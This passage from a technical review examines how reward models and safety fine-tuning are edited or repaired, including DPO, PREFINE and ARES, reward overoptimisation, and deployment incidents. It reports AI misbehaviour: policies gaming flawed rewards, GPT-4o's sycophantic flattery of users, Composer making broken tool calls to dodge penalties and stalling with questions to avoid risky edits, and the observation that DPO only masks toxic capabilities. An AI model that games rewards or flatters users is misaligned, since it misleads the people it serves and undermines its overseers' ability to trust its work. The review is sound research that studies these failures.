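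| Task | Reward: before | Reward: after | Cost: before | Cost: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.99 | 0.86 | 8.01 | 0.15 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.93 | 0.66 | 8.24 | 0.33 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 5.65 | 0.36 |

PREFINE made the policies much safer, and 11 of the 12 ended up within the safety limit. The average reward fell by about a quarter, although Verma and colleagues say that PREFINE keeps the original performance. Some loss may be unavoidable, since several tasks reward the same speed that the limit restricts. PREFINE still earned more reward than the other safe methods on most tasks, and it trained about ten times faster than two of them.

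### Why these are not minimal edits

DPO, SafeDPO and PREFINE lower an average loss over many comparisons instead of solving for the smallest change that corrects a given ranking. They can change any trainable weight, and they don't guarantee that a particular comparison is ranked correctly or check whether a smaller change would have been enough.

These methods discourage large changes in behaviour through $\beta$ and the reference policy, but they don't require the change to be minimal. SafeDPO's data always ranks the safe response above the unsafe one, so, as with PBRR, the loss has no minimum and the size of the change depends partly on when training stops. To bring the implicit reward gap to 5, where the loss for one comparison is below 0.01, training has to multiply the odds of the safe response over the unsafe one by $e^5$ at $\beta = 1$ and by $e^{50}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. PREFINE's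 imitation term keeps the policy near the recorded safe actions, which may differ from what the original policy would have done.

### How little the weights change

DPO can leave a model's weights almost unchanged, even without an explicit limit on how far they move. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2 medium before and after DPO training against toxicity. Every block of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds its own vector to the model's internal vector, and the vectors that promote toxic words were essentially unchanged. Lee and colleagues concluded that the trained model avoids activating them.

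Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They set the activations of the original model's 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO and measured toxicity again. If these neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it does under DPO. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO reached 0.210, so the neurons account for 24% of the reduction. In Gemma 2 2B they account for only 2.5%.

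The rest comes from small shifts spread over the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less in the toxic direction, and nearly all the others pushed more. The reduction in toxicity is the difference between the total decrease and the total increase, both of which are large. Yang and colleagues then copied only the decreases into the original models. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two.

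Changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% can imitate DPO without training. The sign of each change depends on whether the neuron's vector points towards toxicity or away from it. This edit matched or beat DPO in all four models, but the edited models' text overlapped slightly less with reference text from Wikipedia.

Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. If 10,000 neurons each shift the internal vector by 0.001 in the same direction, the total shift is 10, but the Euclidean size of the 10,000 changes is only 0.1. Requiring a cosine similarity of 0.99 is also less strict than it sounds, because a vector can still change by 14% of its length.

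### Hidden or removed?

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring them back. Their measurements make this plausible, since the toxic vectors remain and the improvement depends on many small shifts that partly cancel each other out. They didn't test such disturbances, but other researchers have found that modest changes to a model's weights can undo its safety training.

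How serious this is depends on who can change the model. Anyone with the weights of an open model can change them. A user who can only send prompts can't, so for that user what matters is how often the model gives an unsafe answer, including when the user tries to provoke one. The toxicity experiments used difficult prompts, but not prompts designed to defeat the trained model in particular.

ProFS removes the underlying directions, which goes further than avoiding them. The removal is still incomplete, because ProFS does not edit the attention layers or early feed-forward blocks, and the edited GPT-2 still had a toxicity score of 26.8%.

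Complete removal may also be the wrong aim for dangerous advice. A model that recommends mixing two cleaning products and a model that warns against it may both represent the fact that the mixture releases a toxic gas. Deleting that knowledge would also prevent the warning, so it could be better to keep the knowledge and change only how the model uses it, provided the change lasts.

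## Further training and deployment: whether a corrected preference yields a safe policy

Researchers have judged most edits to reward models by whether they reverse particular comparisons between answers. HARVE's results, for example, are pairwise scores. A reversed comparison means that the reward now favours the safe answer over one dangerous answer, but a policy trained on that reward is not limited to those two answers.

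### A second dangerous answer

A fourth response, added here to the drain example, recommends a different pair of products that also release a toxic gas. The reward model scores it 1.9, just below the first mixture, and nobody has listed it as a problem. The table gives the policy that results from training with $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities.

| Response | No edit | Smallest Euclidean edit, lead of 0.1 | First mixture forbidden outright |
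|---|---|---|---|
| First mixture | 72.7% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Second mixture | 26.8% | 66.5% | 98.2% |
| Safe and helpful | 0.5% | 24.5% | 1.8% |
| Refusal | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Both edits put the safe answer ahead of the first mixture, so both would pass a test on the listed comparison, but the second mixture becomes the top-scoring answer. Forbidding the first mixture barely reduces the share of dangerous answers, from 99.5% to 98.2%, because nearly all the freed probability goes to the answer with the next-highest score. The Euclidean edit reduces the share to 75.5%, but only because it happens to also raise the safe answer's score.

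If the developer had known about both mixtures, an edit of size 0.45 instead of 0.42 would have put the safe answer 0.1 ahead of each. An edit to the reward head might also correct the second mixture by accident. If $d$ is the safe answer's internal vector minus the first mixture's, and $d_2$ is the safe answer's minus the second's, the edit raises the safe answer's lead over the second mixture by $0.6\,(d_2\cdot d)/|d|^2$. This lead starts at −0.4, so the ratio $(d_2\cdot d)/|d|^2$ must exceed two-thirds for the safe answer to come out ahead. Whether it does depends on how similarly the network represents the two mixtures.

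The direct check is to train a policy on the edited reward and read its outputs, as PBRR does in every round. This can take several rounds, since each repair may uncover another bad answer.

### Small errors that training finds

A reward model with very low average error can still produce a policy with high regret, which Fluri and colleagues study in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

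Suppose every ordinary answer to a prompt has a true reward of 0 and a learned score of 0. One dangerous answer has a true reward of −4 but a learned score of +1, and the reference policy gives it once in every thousand responses. The average error under the reference policy is only 0.005 points. In 1,000 test pairs sampled from that policy, the dangerous answer would appear about twice.

Training multiplies the dangerous answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, its probability rises to 0.27%, which lowers the expected true reward only slightly. With $\beta = 0.1$, its probability rises to 95.7%, and the expected true reward falls to −3.8. The reward model's average error on the trained policy's answers is then 4.8 points, nearly a thousand times the original figure, although its scores have not changed. The dangerous answer stays below 1% at $\beta = 0.1$ only if its reference probability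 is below about one in 2.2 million, and a developer is unlikely to find an answer that rare by sampling from the reference policy.

This is an extreme form of overoptimisation. The standard early experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained proxy reward models on that model's preference labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined as the divergence increased further.

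Karwowski and colleagues later explained geometrically why raising a proxy reward can eventually lower the true reward in Markov decision processes. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the possible policies form a many-sided solid. Raising the proxy reward can also raise the true reward until the policy reaches a face of the solid on which the two rewards disagree. Moving further along that face to gain proxy reward then lowers the true reward.

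### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

The 2022 experiments did not yield a clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one in a simplified model. True rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, there are $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. If the policy may move at most $K$ from the reference in KL divergence, the average gain in true reward is at most

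$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term comes from counting answers. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. The first term follows from a general limit on how much a small change in a distribution can change an average.

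With $M = 100{,}000$ and $p = 1\%$, the data term is 7.6 nats, and a policy that moves further than that gains nothing more under this bound. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They selected the best of $n$ answers by proxy score, for $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any $n$. This peak grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.992 across their settings. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so those data don't distinguish the two forms. They reweighted or selected sampled answers and did not train a policy.

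The bound concerns average reward, which is a poor measure of rare dangers. A policy can improve on almost every prompt while its drain advice gets worse. The model also treats all answers as independent, whereas a neural reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones. This generalisation can help, but it can also extend a high score to the second mixture.

One response to sparse data is pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward where few comparisons support the estimate. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the ordinary fitted reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant answers. In the drain example, pessimism would lower the second mixture's score if no comparison resembled it, but it would also lower the scores of good answers that are unfamiliar.

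### A correct ranking can still teach slowly

Weak optimisation has its own problem, because the policy may stop training before the correction has had much effect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of training depends on reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

which measures how widely the reward model spreads the scores of answers that the current policy is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A model can rank every answer correctly while giving all the likely ones nearly the same score.

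Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound grows in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the bound ten times larger. Theorem 2 shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one good answer much higher than everything else and gets nearly all the other comparisons wrong. Theorem 3 shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. Theorems 2 and 3 assume a policy with a separate parameter for every answer, which real language models don't have.

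For a minimal edit, the starting policy matters a great deal. Take a policy that chooses only between the dangerous and the safe drain answer, with one adjustable number for each and no KL penalty. If $p$ is the probability of the safe answer and $m$ its lead, small gradient steps raise the log-odds of the safe answer at a rate proportional to

$$2p(1-p)\,m.$$

A policy trained on the flawed reward with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the safe answer only 0.7% of the time. If the developer corrects the reward and continues training that policy, it starts to improve about 38 times more slowly than one that gives the two answers equally often. Doubling the margin doubles that speed. A developer who keeps the margin as small as possible, or continues from the flawed policy instead of the reference, may therefore end the run with most of the old behaviour intact even though the reward is correct.

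Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order.

The compressed reward was 100% accurate but raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. The gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation with accuracy comes partly from including a reward that the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, and they note that it need not hold for other sets of models.

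High variance doesn't guarantee quality either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward. Long training on the proxies also led to reward hacking, as in PBRR's insulin task, where performance eventually fell.

Razin and colleagues also measured reward models' accuracy separately on answers from the starting policy and on answers from an existing dataset. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer testing an edit should therefore include comparisons between the policy's own answers, and collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

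### How well benchmarks predict trained policies

Benchmark accuracy is quite informative for a reward model that only picks the best of several finished answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per question. Models' scores on the benchmark, where they must find the one right answer among four, correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The tasks covered areas such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, so the figure doesn't measure how well the benchmark predicts safety.

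The benchmark was less useful for policy training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they started from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

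One advantage of editing the reward head is that it keeps the same base model, so the reward model should stay as compatible with the policy as it was before. Replacing the whole reward model with one that scores better could lose that compatibility.

Other work also finds a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy trained on it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and the results of PPO training, and correlations of 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks of personalised preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily give a better chat model, and that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. In its experiments, a policy trained on a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed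 much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluation, which focuses on a reward model's failures, predicts how the trained policy performs better than average accuracy does. That makes sense for safety edits, where serious errors in one category can matter more than small gains in all the others.

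### Repairing the reward model and then the policy

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repaired both a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which served as the policy, and a reward model with 4 billion parameters, then measured the safety of the resulting policy. A third language model wrote harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. The researchers then checked whether the policy responded harmfully and whether the reward model gave harmful answers high scores.

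The repair has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the reward model on the comparisons it got wrong, mixed with ordinary helpfulness data and with harmless requests that models tend to refuse.
2. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on the repaired reward model, using the requests that drew harmful answers and the same two kinds of additional data.

Requests on which both models failed go into both stages. This procedure does not minimize the change to the reward model, so it is a repair but not a minimal edit.

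The table compares the full repair with the original policy, the policy after helpfulness-only training, and the same two-stage procedure using 10,800 general safety comparisons. The policy-only version used the unrepaired reward model. StrongReject and HarmBench are sets of harmful requests. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Test | Original | Helpfulness training | General safety data | Policy only | Both repaired |
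|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, safe answers | 76% | 79% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench, safe answers | 66% | 75% | 88% | 86% | 95% |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 11% | 7% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| MMLU | 57% | 48% | 61% | 58% | 56% |
| GSM8K | 82% | 80% | 77% | 81% | 82% |

The full repair made the policy much safer with little loss of capability. Its MMLU score was eight points above the helpfulness-trained model's but one point below the original model's, so the gain was mostly a recovery of what the earlier training had lost.

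Repairing only the policy raised the HarmBench score by 11 points over the helpfulness-trained model, more than half of the full repair's gain, and the StrongReject score by 15 points, compared with 18 for the full repair. Liang and colleagues argue that training on an unrepaired reward model would keep reinforcing unsafe behaviour, but given these gains, the original reward model must have ranked many of the relevant answers correctly.

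Repairing the reward model seems to help. The comparison in the table is uneven because policy-only repair used 3,000 requests and the full repair used 4,000. However, with only 2,000 requests, the full repair reached 91% on HarmBench, compared with 86% for policy-only repair with 3,000.

The additional data limited side effects. Without the harmless requests, refusals on XSTest rose from 10% to 19%, while StrongReject improved by only two points. Without the general helpfulness data, MMLU fell from 56% to 51%.

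Liang and colleagues then searched the repaired system for failures again, and the share of attempts that exposed one fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The second-mixture example shows why this check is needed, and the result suggests that the repair covered far more than the exact answers used in training. But they looked for the same general kind of failure as before and tested only single text requests, and they note that the repair isn't designed to stop some specialised attacks. They also used the same judging instructions to identify the policy's failures and to score its final safety. But in a check of 100 responses, three human annotators agreed with every "safe" label and 96% of the "unsafe" ones, so the judge seems reliable on responses of this type.

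The results are still much better evidence of safety than flipped comparisons alone. In the sparse Ant experiment, by contrast, most rule violations remained after the reward patches.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

Developers of deployed systems combine many reward signals, and the combination can cause a fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, whose rollout finished on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

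OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy by favouring agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the contribution of each change.

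A made-up example shows how this can happen when only the weights change. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid answer by 1.0 and the ratings favour a flattering one by 1.5. The candid answer leads by 0.25 when the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the ratings 0.5, but trails by 0.25 when the weights are 0.8 and 0.7. To restore the original lead by editing only the primary reward, a developer would have to widen the candid answer's lead there from 1.0 to about 1.63, and the next change in weights could undo the repair.

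OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The live trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if users reward flattery, the same bias enters both the training signal and the test.

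On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI doesn't compare the rollback with correcting the reward, but its account suggests why rolling back was sensible. The older model already existed and people had used it, while a corrected reward would have needed further training. OpenAI was also still working out which changes had caused the fault, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have confirmed a repair. For the longer term, OpenAI promises in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its core training techniques, system prompts and guardrails.

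### Later faults traced to a reward

In a much less serious case, OpenAI identified the responsible reward more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several OpenAI models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

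OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with those words higher. Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet use of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because later training reused answers the models had written.

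A preference that has already shaped one policy may also have entered the training data for the next, which complicates repairing the reward. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Correcting the scores alone would have left the examples in the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it showed the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction against it for Codex, its coding tool.

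Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports a closer equivalent to a small reward correction. It trains its coding model, Composer, on real use. At first, broken tool calls (failed attempts to use a program) never received a negative reward, so Composer could avoid a penalty on a task it was likely to fail by making one. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward function to stabilise that rate.

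These corrections target specific incentives, but Cursor does not describe solving for the smallest change or editing a learned reward model's weights. OpenAI does not describe doing either in the sycophancy case, where it restored an old model, or in the goblin case, where it removed a whole reward signal.
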